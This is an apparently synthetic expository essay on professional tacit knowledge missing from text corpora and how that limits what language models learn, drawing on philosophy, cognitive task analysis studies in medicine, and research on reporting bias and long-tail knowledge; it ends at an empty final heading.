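# Tacit expertise missing from text corpora and its effect on language model competence

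## What tacit expertise is and what language models learn from

Tacit expertise is professional know-how that its holders use but have not put into words, either because they cannot or because they never needed to. A machinist who hears that a cutting tool is about to chatter has it, and so does a negotiator who senses that the other side is ready to move. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone has stated in words, numbers or diagrams for others to use. Philosophers drew this distinction in the middle of the twentieth century. It now matters in practice because large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from writing. How far to trust a model in a given profession therefore depends in part on how much of that profession's knowledge was never written down.

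*Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) gives an example of tacit expertise in medicine. In Flanders in 2004, general practitioners and community paediatricians examined 3,890 children with an acute illness. For each child they recorded a clinical impression, which was a judgement of severity based on the history and examination, and any "gut feeling" that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why. The study compared these notes with hospital records. The doctors had assessed 3,369 of the children as not seriously ill, but six of these later went into hospital with a serious infection. Acting on gut feeling might have caught two of the six, with 44 false alarms. Among these 3,369 children, a gut feeling was about 25 times as common in those who turned out to be seriously ill as in the rest, but the estimate is imprecise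 because there were so few cases (95% confidence interval 8 to 82).

The researchers then looked for what explained the gut feelings. The strongest contextual factor was the parents' concern that this illness was unlike earlier ones; the child's drowsiness, breathing, weight loss and convulsions also mattered. Together, all the factors accounted for only about a third of the variation. So people and models can now read part of what the doctors could not explain on the spot in a medical journal, but most of it is not there. More experienced doctors had fewer gut feelings, and theirs were no more accurate, perhaps because they had come to include the cues in their ordinary assessment.

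### Knowing how and being able to tell

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) gave the classic argument that ability is not a stock of facts. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, he argued against the view that acting intelligently means considering the right rule and then carrying it out. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a poor one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The poor player memorizes them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Adding a maxim about when to use the others does not help, because that one can also be applied stupidly, and so can any maxim added after it.

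Ryle held that one can always, at least in principle, explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, for example at persuading juries. But he denied that hearing the explanation makes the listener skilled.

Many philosophers now resist Ryle's conclusion. One objection, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, is that people act on facts without first contemplating them, as when someone turns a doorknob on the way out of a room. If so, the endless chain never starts. Ryle's opponents hold that knowing how to swim is just knowing, about some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. But an instructor can point to a swimmer and truthfully tell a beginner that this is a way to swim, and the beginner may still be unable to do it. Ryle's opponents usually answer that the swimmer knows the same fact in a distinctively practical way, an idea critics find obscure. The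 dispute matters little for judging a language model, because neither side thinks the instructor's sentence is enough to give someone the ability to swim.

Ryle was concerned with what listeners fail to learn from being told. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, was concerned with what people know but cannot tell, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier article *Tacit Knowing* (1962) explains the mechanism more clearly. Polanyi observed that a skilled person attends to a whole, such as the road ahead or the patient's illness, while relying on many details, such as small shifts of balance or the signs that make up the look of a disease. Turning attention to the details spoils the performance, as when a batsman watches his bat and misses the ball. Textbooks give medical students the symptoms of each disease, but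 Polanyi thought that knowledge was useless until the student had learned to apply it at the bedside.

People may also be wrong about what they rely on. Polanyi described experiments in which psychologists showed subjects nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but picked out the wrong ones when questioned. So the text corpus on which developers train a model, besides having gaps, may contain sincere accounts in which experts misdescribe how they work.

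Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, and that this may help in training. But he thought a learner who has mastered these movements must still discover the knack of putting them together.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins began studying tacit knowledge in the early 1970s, by looking at how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. He later decided that the term covered three different things, and distinguished them in his 2010 book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*.

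Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins describes it as tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear. Much of what the laser builders had to learn from one another was relational.

Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body. The usual example is balancing on a bicycle. A professional example is percussion, in which a doctor taps the patient's body and judges by touch and sound together. Science can in principle describe such knowledge even when the person who has it cannot. In *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, the physician Stephen Henry gives the example of a rash that comes and goes with tiny changes in body temperature and antibody levels, which the patient cannot sense but an instrument could track.

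Collective tacit knowledge is held in the practices of a community. Keeping a bicycle upright is a somatic skill, but riding it in traffic also depends on knowing what other road users expect. One of Henry's patients was satisfied with her doctor because he was much kinder than the last one, and no formula defines kindness in a doctor. In Collins's example of the master baker, machines can take over much of the work, but judging how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable draws on collective knowledge.

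The three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person who lacks them, which helps explain why nobody had separated them before. Collins thinks that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that collective knowledge will remain tacit "as far as we can foresee". Henry found that relational knowledge dominated in practice. He and his colleagues filmed routine office visits, then interviewed the doctors and patients about the recordings. Most of the comments concerned things they had simply not noticed at the time. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to write expertise down, but interviews can only reveal what people are able to put into words, so the method favours finding relational knowledge.

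### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on an enormous number of adjustable values, called weights, which developers set in stages.

During pretraining, the model processes a text corpus and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The standard penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. Over a very large number of these adjustments, the model learns whatever helps it predict text, for instance that "Paris" is a likely continuation of "The Eiffel Tower is in".

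The training penalty depends only on how well the model predicts text. If a doctor's note reads "viral illness, reassured mother", the model learns to predict notes like that one, but it learns nothing about what the doctor saw in the child's face unless that changed the wording. However, a model can learn regularities that no writer stated if they shape what people write. Native speakers follow rules of grammar that few of them could recite, and Budding (2025) notes in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that there is fairly robust evidence that language models learn those rules.

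Budding's main argument is about whether a model can itself hold tacit knowledge. She uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition, which says that a system tacitly knows a rule if one internal mechanism produces all the behaviour the rule covers, without the rule being written out anywhere. Her evidence, which she calls preliminary, is that when researchers edited one stored fact in GPT-J, an early model, the change carried over to paraphrases. This is evidence about how a model stores what it has learned, and does not show whether a surgeon's know-how was in the corpus.

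In post-training, developers train the model further on demonstrations of good answers, people's ratings of its answers, and tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that runs correctly. An expert can prefer one answer to another without explaining why, so a judgement that the expert could never put into words may still shape the weights. But the expert rates only what is on the screen. A paediatrician who rates written advice about a feverish child conveys a judgement of the advice but nothing about how the child looked. Checkable tasks do not depend on the expert's words either, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts, but they require a result that someone can check quickly and at low cost.

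The last source is the input a model receives during use, including the question, documents, photographs, instrument readings, or a skill file (a written package of procedures). Ordinarily this input does not change the weights, so the user has to supply it again next time. Many current models accept images and sound as well as text, and developers also train them on such material. This helps when a camera or microphone can pick up the cue an expert relies on, but not when the cue is something like the resistance a surgeon feels through the scalpel.

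### Polanyi's paradox

Conventional software does what a programmer has spelled out, so unstated knowledge is a barrier to automation. The labour economist David Autor named this difficulty in a 2014 paper, *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. Computers had taken over routine clerical and production work, where someone could write down every step. They had made much less progress in professional work that calls for judgement and manual work that calls for adaptability, because people in both kinds of work follow rules they cannot state.

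Autor also described a way around this problem, in which computer scientists were building machines that infer the rules from human examples instead of asking people for them. Two years later AlphaGo, a program by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Strong players often cannot say why a move is good, but they had left records of many games from which a program could learn. Henry doubted that anyone could build a machine to recognise a rash that changed its shape and place on the body. Software now sorts photographs of skin conditions after learning from images that dermatologists labelled, and nobody had to define a rash. But a photograph does not show whether a rash is troublesome enough to deserve a doctor's time, a judgement that Henry also counted as collective knowledge.

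In 2014, Autor thought the obstacles to replacing people in tasks that need common sense and creativity remained immense, a judgement that has dated quickly. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), he stressed AI's capacity to combine information and rules with acquired experience. He argued that AI could let a wider set of workers make some of the decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other elite experts, though he did not forecast that it would.

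AlphaGo, the skin software and grammar show that AI can use tacit knowledge no one has put into words. They are counterexamples to a stricter form of the older view, found in Brookings' *Why gen AI can’t fully replace us (for now)*, that AI can use tacit knowledge only after someone has extracted it and expressed it verbally. A learning system needs examples that pair the situation an expert faced with what the expert did. Go records include both, but the clinic note about the viral illness includes the decision and little of the situation, as is normal for written records of much professional work.

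### Four reasons why knowledge is missing from a corpus

Knowledge may be missing from text because nobody can put it into words. Examples are the feel of percussion and whatever remained of the Flemish doctors' gut feeling after the statistical analysis. Only this kind of knowledge is tacit in the strict sense. Interviews recover some of it, and instruments, recordings and expert ratings can capture some of the rest without words. Text partly captures collective knowledge, because a community that writes a great deal reveals some of its practice in its prose. A model may learn to use a field's language fluently from that prose without being able to practise the field, which Collins calls interactional expertise.

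Often, though, expertise is missing from text because nobody bothered to write it down. For example, a laboratory's published method may leave out a step that everyone in the building takes for granted. This is also tacit expertise in the broad sense, since people use it without having put it into words, but a good question or an hour of watching may be enough to bring it out. Structured interviews and observation are most useful for this kind of expertise.

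Other knowledge is missing because its holders withheld it, such as trade secrets, privileged conversations between lawyer and client, and the lowest price a seller would accept. Collins classes secrets as relational tacit knowledge, since an outsider experiences them in the same way as any other gap. They need a different remedy, however. The holder can already state the knowledge, so obtaining it depends on permission, payment or the law rather than skilful interviewing. This obstacle may also be growing, as people begin to limit access to their data or charge for it.

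Finally, the knowledge may be written down but private, as in patient charts, maintenance logs or files on past insurance claims. This knowledge is already explicit, so no one needs to elicit it from experts. Within the limits of privacy law, a hospital or firm can give its own records to a model at the time of use or pay for further training on them. However, if a chart omits how the patient looked, the model can't learn that from the chart.

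A single judgement can involve several of these at once. In Flanders, the hospital outcomes were in private files until the researchers collected them from ten regional hospitals. Any doctor could have written down the parents' worry. The analysis left about two thirds of what set off the gut feeling unexplained.

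## Finding out what experts leave unwritten

In the 1970s and 1980s, the builders of expert systems tried to obtain unwritten expertise by interviewing specialists. An expert system was a program that drew conclusions from a large stock of if–then rules. MYCIN, a well-known example from Stanford University, used several hundred rules to work out which bacteria were probably causing a serious infection and which antibiotics to give. A "knowledge engineer" coded the specialists' answers as rules, ran the program on sample cases, and went back to the specialists whenever it got one wrong. The interviews took so long that Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who led much of this work, called acquiring knowledge the field's bottleneck.

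Specialists asked to explain their work in general terms tend to give the textbook procedure, and think of the exceptions only when a particular case reminds them. Practice makes this worse, because skilled people stop paying attention to steps that a beginner has to think about. Psychologists therefore developed interviews that start from a particular case.

### How cognitive task analysis works

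Cognitive task analysis is a set of interviewing and observation techniques for identifying the cues and decisions that experts leave out when they describe their own work. It developed from the late 1970s, as machines took over repetitive physical work and a list of a worker's visible actions captured less and less of the job. Militello (2026), who has worked on such techniques for more than thirty years, reviews this history in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*. The most established technique is the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues published in 1989.

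The interviewer first asks the expert to recall one difficult incident they handled in person. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, did this with 19 nurses from the neonatal intensive care units of three hospitals. She asked about necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel infection that mostly affects very small newborns and kills 20 to 40% of those who get it. Each nurse first described a case in which they had correctly suspected the disease. That question alone would have collected only successes, but Militello then asked for a false alarm and for a case in which the nurse had missed the early signs.

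Next, the interviewer and the expert lay the incident out on a timeline and mark each point where the expert's view of the situation changed. The nurses in Militello's study described 117 such changes, nearly four per incident. The timeline makes it easier to separate what a nurse thought at the time from what they found out later.

The interviewer then goes back over the timeline and asks, at each point, what the expert noticed, what they took it to mean, what they did, what they considered and rejected, and where a less experienced colleague would have gone wrong. If a nurse answers that the baby looked bad, the interviewer asks what had changed since the last feed. Such an interview takes up to two hours.

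Finally, the analysts compare incidents, compile a list of cues and decisions, and show it to an expert they did not interview. This catches one person's odd habits, though experts trained in the same tradition may share a mistake. Some teams now consult a panel. *Using the Delphi Technique and Critical Decisions Method* (2026), a study of sepsis training for nursing students, paired the interviews with a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions in rounds until they approach agreement. The panel decided what the training should contain and how to deliver it.

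The method depends on memory. Militello's 2026 review cites research in which people described the same incidents in the same way three and five months after the first interview. But people can be consistently wrong about what prompted a decision, as Polanyi's example of the nonsense syllables suggests. One remedy is to show experts the work again. In *Dissecting cardiac surgery*, researchers showed nine experts video clips of coronary bypass operations and asked what was going through their minds. From the answers, the researchers drew 137 separate items, including 33 decision points and 43 pitfalls.

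Interviewers also need little training. Militello led the development of a shorter version for the US Navy, and 23 graduate students used it to interview firefighters and naval electronic warfare technicians after a six-hour workshop. Reviewers who did not know which students had learned the technique found the resulting material relevant and accurate.

### How much experts leave out

The clearest measurements of what experts omit come from surgery. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that keeps blood flowing past an injury in the thigh. Four surgeons described the procedure from memory, five described it with instruments and visual aids available, and one, chosen at random, had a cognitive task analysis interview. Surgeons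 without help omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. The interview produced an account about 70% more complete and accurate than the others. But only one surgeon was interviewed, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from the interview and how much from the surgeon.

A second study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), avoids that problem by comparing what surgeons teach with what the same surgeons say in interviews. Researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the throat to open an airway, and then interviewed them. The researchers also built a checklist of 46 steps from interviews with three other surgeons. While teaching, the experts left out on average 10 of the 14 items of clinical knowledge, 14 of the 27 actions and between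 three and four of the five decisions. They explained how to perform an action, rather than just naming it, only 13% of the time. In the interviews, the experts described 44% of the steps without help and 66% after prompts.

Even under skilled questioning, surgeons left out a third of the steps, although other surgeons had mentioned them, which is a good reason to interview several experts. Some of the omissions may also occur because teachers skip what a student already knows. The checklist consists of things surgeons said, so it leaves out anything no surgeon can put into words, such as how the right spot on the throat feels under a finger. These rates therefore mainly measure relational tacit knowledge, the kind that people could state but haven't. Both studies are tiny, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general finding that experts omit decisions even more often than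 actions.

When experts can't or don't state their methods, records of their behaviour may reveal more. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* that advice helped novices more when a model inferred it from expert tutors' replies to pupils than when it came from interviews with experts.

Textbooks may cover what a surgeon leaves out of a lesson, but Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter looked for cues that textbooks omit. In 1993 they reported interviews with 17 experienced neonatal nurses, who described how they had recognised infection in premature babies. Of the 70 cues in these accounts, 25 appeared in none of the medical or training texts they consulted. According to Militello's 2026 review, an independent group of nurses judged the findings accurate, useful and specific. This shows that other nurses recognised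 the cues, but not how often the same cues appear in babies without infection.

Even a cue with a familiar name can take unwritten judgement to assess. Patterson, Militello and colleagues (2016), in *Leveraging the Critical Decision Method to Develop Simulation-Based Training for Early Recognition*, studied how doctors at a children's hospital in Cincinnati notice sepsis, the body's damaging reaction to an infection. Fourteen doctors, from interns to senior faculty, described 23 cases. One important cue was capillary refill, the time that colour takes to return after someone presses on the skin. Militello explains that the doctors checked it in different ways and that assessing it took judgement. A chart that records only "refill delayed" omits both the method and the judgement, and a model trained on the chart cannot recover them.

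In some trades, colleagues talk about what they know but seldom write it down. In the 1980s the anthropologist Julian Orr followed Xerox photocopier technicians, whose work he described in *Talking about Machines* (1996). The company's manuals prescribed a fixed sequence of tests, which failed when a machine had a fault that the manuals' writers had not foreseen. In one case, a technician and a specialist faced a machine whose error codes pointed to the wrong fault. They told each other stories about similar machines until they had an explanation that fitted the symptoms. Technicians repeated such stories over lunch, and the whole group learned from them. Orr described the technicians' practice closely but did not measure how much the stories improved repairs.

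In 1974 Harry Collins reported on British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser developed by a Canadian defence laboratory. Although publishing methods is part of a scientist's job, no laboratory succeeded by using written sources alone. Those that succeeded had contact with someone who had already built a working laser, and contact with a go-between who had not built one did not help. Some scientists withheld details on purpose, while others left out details they did not know mattered. For instance, builders who copied the layout of a working laser kept a certain electrical lead short without realising that a longer one would stop the device from working. They could not have told an interviewer about this.

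### Whether the unwritten judgement is worth having

What experts leave unwritten may also be wrong. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was known for spotting typhoid before it developed. He felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease he predicted. His record must have looked excellent to him and his colleagues.

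The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from opposing traditions. Kahneman had made his name studying errors of intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose intuitions served them well. They agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The setting must be regular enough for the available cues to predict outcomes, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is sound. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that the second condition depends on the first, because experience gives accurate feedback only when the task is predictable.

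Some professions meet these conditions better than others, and so do some tasks within a profession. Nurses, physicians and auditors have appeared among both the professions with good judgement and those with poor judgement. A neonatal nurse who suspects an infection usually finds out within a day or two. A family doctor who sends a feverish child home may never hear what happened next, which might be why experienced doctors' gut feelings in the Flemish study were no more accurate than those of less experienced doctors. A negotiator almost never learns the lowest price the other side would have taken.

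The Flemish findings on gut feeling look weaker alongside later studies, and the 25-fold figure rests on only two seriously ill children. Van den Bruel and colleagues also found that doctors were less likely to have a gut feeling about a child with diarrhoea, which is probably an error because diarrhoea can be an early sign of sepsis. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* covers 8,394 children in England with coughs and respiratory infections. Clinicians who had a gut feeling that something was wrong prescribed more antibiotics and referred more children to hospital. Once the researchers allowed for recorded symptoms and signs, however, gut feeling did not predict which children would come back sicker.

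The English result may mean that gut feeling consists largely of signs a clinician can record, such as pallor, wheezing and low energy, in which case a good chart holds most of its value. Or gut feeling may have been right, and the extra treatment may have prevented the deterioration that would have confirmed it. An observational study cannot easily separate these possibilities. In *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a study of feverish children in hospital, gut feeling again had limited value, especially when it came from junior doctors. A sense of reassurance, the impression that the illness would pass by itself, did predict that a child had no serious bacterial infection. Parents' concern, which had strongly influenced gut feeling in Flanders, was of little use here, possibly because most parents who bring a feverish child to hospital are already worried.

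Researchers have also struggled to show that experts do better in tests built on their own cues. The Cincinnati team turned its interviews into simulated cases, in which staff packed a mannequin's hands and feet in ice to mimic poor circulation. In 54 sepsis simulations, 18 doctors recognised the condition 19 times. The odds of recognising it were 2.6 times as high for experts as for novices, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 13.8. Militello treats this as evidence that experts did better, but an interval that wide is also compatible with no difference.

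The psychologist Paul Meehl raised a more general challenge in 1954, when he reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies in medicine and psychology in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians in only 6 to 16%. The formulas kept their advantage even over experienced clinicians. One advantage of formulas is that they give the same answer to the same case every time, whereas people are swayed by mood, fatigue and irrelevant detail. Kahneman and Klein thought this consistency mattered most where cues are weak, because people use weak cues inconsistently, and where cues are almost perfect, because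 people's attention lapses.

Most of these comparisons test who better combines information that has already been collected. They provide less evidence about who notices that information, and a formula needs someone to supply its inputs. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule for ruling out serious infection in children in primary care. It counts a child as low risk if they are not short of breath, have a temperature no higher than 39.5°C, do not have diarrhoea while aged 12 to 30 months, and do not give the clinician a gut feeling that something is wrong. The rule flags 97% of seriously ill children and clears 87% of the rest.

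This rule includes the doctor's unexplained judgement. It also corrects that judgement by counting diarrhoea as a warning sign in the toddlers for whom doctors might find it reassuring. This suggests that an expert's list of cues is often more useful than the expert's overall verdict, provided that somebody checks the cues against outcomes.

### An inventory for one occupation

Militello's 1995 interviews are detailed enough to show what neonatal nurses know about necrotising enterocolitis that their textbooks leave out. The textbooks she consulted listed the common signs, but they concentrated on the abdomen and did not separate early signs from late ones. This is a serious gap because almost every baby in intensive care shows some of the early signs at some point. The table lists what the nurses added. The kinds of tacit knowledge are Collins's, and assigning them is a matter of interpretation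 because Militello did not use his terms.

| What the nurse knows | Kind | How the interviews revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Which signs come first. A growing belly, milk left in the stomach, hidden blood in the stool and visible loops of bowel come early. A discoloured, hard or silent belly comes late. | Relational | Militello recorded how worried the nurse was when each sign appeared, then compared incidents |
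| Which signs to look for away from the belly, such as a change of colour, less activity, more pauses in breathing or an unstable temperature | Relational | Nurses described everything they had noticed at each point on the timeline |
| Which combinations matter. One or two early belly signs mean closer watching. Two or more, together with signs of infection, usually mean a call to the doctor. | Relational | Militello sorted the 117 changes of view by level of concern |
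| What is normal for this baby. An odd reading sends the nurse to the chart to look for another explanation. | Relational, though the baby's history is in private records | Nurses described what they did after noticing a sign |
| When a worry is strong enough to justify calling a doctor | Partly collective | Militello coded what nurses did at each point |
| The "look" of the baby | Probably somatic | Nurses named it, but the published list does not break it down further |

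Most of the entries are relational, as one would expect from interviews. Militello published them, so they are now explicit and a text corpus could include them. The last two rows are less complete. Two people independently coded a sample of the material, and they agreed least on the nurses' actions, with a kappa of 0.495, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the "look" of the baby, the inventory gives only a name. Going further would require photographs or video of babies before and after the disease developed.

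The inventory has other weaknesses. The 19 nurses supplied only about 30 incidents, so most cannot have given all three kinds of case Militello asked for, and successes may be over-represented. Militello also did not count how often each sign occurred in babies who never developed the disease. A hospital could do this from its own charts for most of the signs in the first three rows, if its nurses had recorded them. Nurses with two or three years' experience used much the same strategies as those with ten. Militello suggested that two years may be enough to learn them, which would mean that nurses learn this expertise quickly from one another on the ward, even though it is missing from the textbooks.

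## Estimating how much unwritten expertise reaches a model through text

Neonatal nurses learn things on the ward that their textbooks leave out. Most of what a language model learns of their expertise has to come from text. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, sets an upper limit on how much can reach the model that way.

### The ceiling

Call the expertise *K*, the text corpus *T* and the trained model *M*. What experts know influences what people write, and the writing determines the model's weights. If text is the model's only source, then

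*I*(*K*;*M*) ≤ *I*(*K*;*T*)

Here *I* is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If doctors write the same notes whether or not they noticed a certain sign, the mutual information between the sign and the notes is zero. The inequality holds because training is a calculation on the text, plus random numbers unrelated to *K*. A person examining the model can't learn anything about *K* that they couldn't have learned from the corpus. A larger model or better training can bring the left side closer to the right side but can't make it exceed it.

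Suppose 20% of a clinic's patients show a bedside cue, such as a particular kind of listlessness. Half of the patients with the cue turn out to be seriously ill, against 5% of those without it. Out of 1,000 patients, 200 have the cue and 100 of them are seriously ill, while 800 lack it and 40 of them are seriously ill. A doctor who recognises the cue puts the risk at 50% for patients who have it and 5% for those who don't.

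If the doctors never mention the cue in their notes, and the notes don't otherwise differ between the two groups, a model trained on the notes and outcomes can learn only that 140 of the 1,000 patients are ill. Its best prediction is then a 14% risk for everyone. This prediction is perfectly calibrated, because 14% of the patients given that risk are ill. But it has no discrimination, since patients with and without the illness get the same number. Checking calibration alone would not reveal this problem. A doctor who referred the 200 patients with the cue, by contrast, would catch 100 of the 140 who are ill.

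Knowing whether a patient has the cue reduces the uncertainty about illness by 0.155 bits, from 0.584 to 0.429. None of that information reaches the model. If the doctors noted the cue in half of the patients who had it, the model could predict a 50% chance of illness for one patient in ten and 10% for the rest. That would reduce the uncertainty by 0.062 bits, or 40% of the full amount. More than half of the information is lost because a patient whose note doesn't mention the cue may still have it.

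The model in this example lacks both the general rule that the cue signals illness and information on whether this patient has the cue. A single article with the 50% and 5% figures would add the rule to the corpus, as the Flemish study did for gut feeling. But the model's best estimate would still be 14% until somebody at the bedside looked for the cue and reported it.

The ceiling covers only what arrives as text, and not photographs, sensor readings or the results of a model's own attempts at checkable tasks.

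### Why text is skewed as well as incomplete

The notes in the example are accurate but incomplete. Real text also misrepresents how often things happen, because people write about what seems worth mentioning. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) demonstrates this with counts from about a trillion words of web text collected around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "blinked" 391,000 times, so a program that treated word counts as event frequencies would rank murder as more common than blinking. "Was late" appeared about 15 times as often as "was on time".

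Writers are especially likely to leave out facts that everyone can see. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024), a set of tests of basic knowledge, gives the example that bananas are typically yellow, which people write down less often than one might expect.

Image captions allow a better measurement, because researchers can compare the description with the thing described. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of billions of captioned web images used to train models, stated where one object was in relation to another. They explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which people say as much as the listener needs and no more. For example, someone who posts a photo from a match writes "at the game today!" and doesn't say how many spectators there were.

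Collecting more captions of the same kind did little to help. Kamath and colleagues compared 32 versions of a model trained on LAION that differed in model size and amount of data. The larger versions were no better at questions about position or before and after, and improved only slowly at counting. Adding translated captions from other languages did not help either.

People supplied much more of the missing information when asked for it directly. In the study, participants captioned the same 100 images under different instructions. Under the instructions of a widely used dataset, 2 captions in 100 mentioned something absent from the picture, and 2 mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions asked for these things, those figures rose to 52 and 44. Asking only for longer captions produced more of what people were already inclined to say. Interviewing surgeons about their decisions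 works for the same reason, since specific questions draw out what they would otherwise leave unsaid.

The best of the study's newest models, from 2024, had nearly closed the gap on position and time. OpenAI's o1 scored 98% and 97% on these, but only 65% on negation, where guessing would give 25%. OpenAI doesn't disclose the model's training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better captions.

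Professionals write for colleagues, who need even less explained than strangers do. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, asked several language models whether an interferometer could detect an unusual form of gravitational wave. These interferometers compare laser light sent down two arms, each kilometres long. Most of the answers were bland, but some contained odd suggestions that overlooked basic facts, such as the fact that the instrument cannot be turned to face another way. A physicist who has worked with one would hardly think to write that down. However, the question was specialised, and it is hard to be sure that missing text caused the mistakes.

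Journals also favour remarkable cases. If doctors wrote up the 100 patients in the example who had the cue and were ill, but not the 100 who had it and were well, a model would learn that the cue nearly always means serious illness. The inventory of neonatal nurses' cues has a milder version of this problem because it lacks counts from healthy babies. Such text can also make a model overconfident.

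Some expertise appears in writing, but only a few times. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how this rarity affects accuracy on trivia questions. For a question about where Dante was born, for example, they counted the training documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

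People given the background text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not inherently harder. Deleting the relevant documents for some questions and retraining a smaller model without them sharply reduced its accuracy on questions that had previously had many documents. Different corpora tended to have few documents on the same questions, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 in the number of documents per question, so combining them would add little.

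Kandpal and colleagues estimated from their trend that a model would need about a quadrillion weights to do well on rare facts. That projection is now mainly of historical interest because it assumed that the model had to answer from memory, and developers now commonly let models search for documents. The study's own tests already showed that the model depended much less on its pretraining data when a search found a relevant document. Search helps less when the question doesn't indicate what to look for. A model that searches for necrotising enterocolitis can find Militello's list of early signs, but a parent or junior nurse who describes a slightly pale baby may not prompt that search.

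### Traces of what nobody stated

The ceiling depends on how much the corpus reveals about the expertise, which can be a good deal more than anyone in it states. If the doctors in the example never mention the cue, but order a blood test for 80% of patients with the cue and 10% of those without it, and record the order, a model can learn that 35% of patients with a test order are ill, against 7% of the others. This recovers a little under half of the cue's value. However, the model is relying on the doctor's reaction to the cue, so if it has to advise before any doctor has examined the patient, it has no test order to use and its best prediction is 14% again.

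Other kinds of writing contain similar traces. A discharge letter shows whether the first doctor's worry was justified, and a case report may describe how several doctors missed a diagnosis. Tradespeople on internet forums answer questions that manuals don't cover, often from beginners. A transcript of a hearing or a sales call records people's words in order, but not their tone.

For such traces to be useful, a model has to combine hints from many documents, none of which contains the answer. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether models can do this. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of distance or direction between well-known cities and five places with invented names such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so no single statement identified the place. When asked which city a name stood for, the model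 gave the right answer, such as Paris, 56% of the time on average, without first working through the problem in writing. It could also often pick out a typical food of the place from among the foods of neighbouring countries.

In another test, the models trained on the results of individual coin flips. Some saw a coin that landed heads 70% of the time, and others saw one that landed heads 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so a model could only do it by pooling many examples. The researchers could tell which coin each model had trained on from the probabilities it gave in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5, and in all eight with the stronger GPT-4.

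Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable. GPT-3.5 often failed when the hidden pattern was more complicated, and GPT-4 did better on every task that both models attempted. The data were also far tidier than any profession's records. Each city had about 5,000 examples under one consistent name, whereas clinical notes do not label the patients who had the unmentioned cue.

One of the tasks came closer to that situation. The models had to predict numbers that came from one of two hidden rules, and the examples weren't labeled with the rule in use. When the models were asked afterwards to identify the pair of rules, they did better than chance but still poorly.

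These results are consistent with the ceiling, because every distance in the training data depended on where City 50337 was. The text as a whole therefore contained the answer, even though no single sentence stated it. The results do refute the simpler view that a model can state only what some author has already stated.

Later work extended the finding from facts to behaviour. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models could use facts from earlier training to interpret examples of behaviour they saw later. The paper also cites experiments by Betley and colleagues, in which models trained to behave in a certain way could then describe that behaviour. Surgeons often can't describe what they do in an operation. Cho and colleagues' study of tutors, in which a model drew useful advice from tutors' replies to pupils, is closer to professional practice.

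### Learning a field's language without practising it

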